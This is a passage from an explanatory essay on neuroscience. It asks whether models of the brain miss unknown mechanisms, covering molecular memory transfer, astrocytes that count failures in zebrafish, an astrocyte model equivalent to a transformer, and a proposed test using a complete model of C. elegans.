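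In 2018 David Glanzman's team injected RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks into slugs that hadn't, and the recipients became more sensitive to touch. This suggests that molecules can carry some effects of experience from one animal to another. But general sensitivity contains very little information, so the result falls far short of showing that molecules can store something as specific as a number.

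If Gallistel is right, brains would be more like ordinary computers, which store numbers in memory and read them out. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind used backpropagation to train a network to write to and read from a separate memory. So most models of the brain would be missing a principle, but one that engineers already know.

### Cells that don't fire

Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that do not send electrical spikes as neurons do. A single astrocyte in a rodent's brain touches around 100,000 synapses, responds to the chemicals released there, and can release chemicals of its own. Textbooks long described astrocytes as just support cells that feed neurons and clean up after them.

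Astrocytes can also affect behaviour. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues placed young zebrafish in a virtual environment, then stopped their swimming from moving them forward. The fish struggled for a while and gave up. Calcium built up in their astrocytes with each failed attempt, apparently providing a running record of failures. The fish kept trying when the researchers disabled these cells and stopped when the researchers activated them.

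A simple unit in an artificial network can count in the same way. Suppose it keeps 90% of its value $a$ at each step and adds 1 for every failure:

$$a \leftarrow 0.9a + 1$$

Starting from zero, $a$ passes 5 at the seventh failure in a row. If the fish gives up at 5, occasional failures won't stop it, because $a$ falls between them.

Besides counting, astrocytes may contribute to learning and memory. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues grafted human cells that develop into astrocytes into the brains of mice, and these mice learned several tasks faster than mice without human cells. In 2024 Michael Williamson and colleagues reported that mice froze in one place when the researchers reactivated astrocytes that had been active while the mice learned to fear another. Neither experiment shows what the astrocytes compute, and both effects might come from changes in the neurons around them.

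In 2025, Leo Kozachkov and colleagues published a model of what astrocytes could compute. In the model, signals travelling inside an astrocyte connect the many synapses it touches, and the network can store more memories per neuron than comparable models without astrocytes. The model has not been confirmed in animals. One version of it is mathematically equivalent to a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. If the theory is correct, astrocytes use a principle that older brain models lack but that engineers arrived at independently.

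### Putting in all the known parts

If a model fails because its builders left out known parts, the failure is not evidence of unknown ones. This is the case with models of the worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a later modelling study, states that its simulations leave out the signalling outside synapses that the atlas captures. A model that included every known part and still failed would be much better evidence that something undiscovered is involved.

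The worm is the best animal for such a test because it has so few neurons and biologists have studied them so thoroughly. A convincing version would go like this:

1. Build a model with all the chemical and electrical synapses, the peptides and their receptors, and realistic behaviour for each type of cell.
2. Set the unknown numbers using the responses of some worms to stimulation.
3. Predict what other worms will do in new experiments, such as stimulating two neurons together or removing a peptide.
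4. Compare the model's errors with the differences between one worm and another, since no model can do better than that.

Step 4 could still fail because there were too few measurements to find the right numbers. To check this, researchers could simulate a worm containing only the known parts and take the same measurements from it, with the same amount of noise. If the procedure predicted the simulated worm well and the real one badly, lack of data would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

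The pattern of errors might then suggest where to look. If the errors were concentrated in neurons that share a particular gene, an unknown chemical signal would be a likely cause. If they depended on what had happened to the worm hours earlier, that would suggest memory inside cells. For larger brains, it would help to have data on wiring and activity from the same individual. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* mentions a preliminary dataset of this kind for a young zebrafish.

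Even if researchers found an unknown mechanism in this way, cognition might not depend on it. They could test this by training a network without the mechanism on whatever task the animal uses it for, and checking whether the network needs much more experience than the animal does to learn the task.
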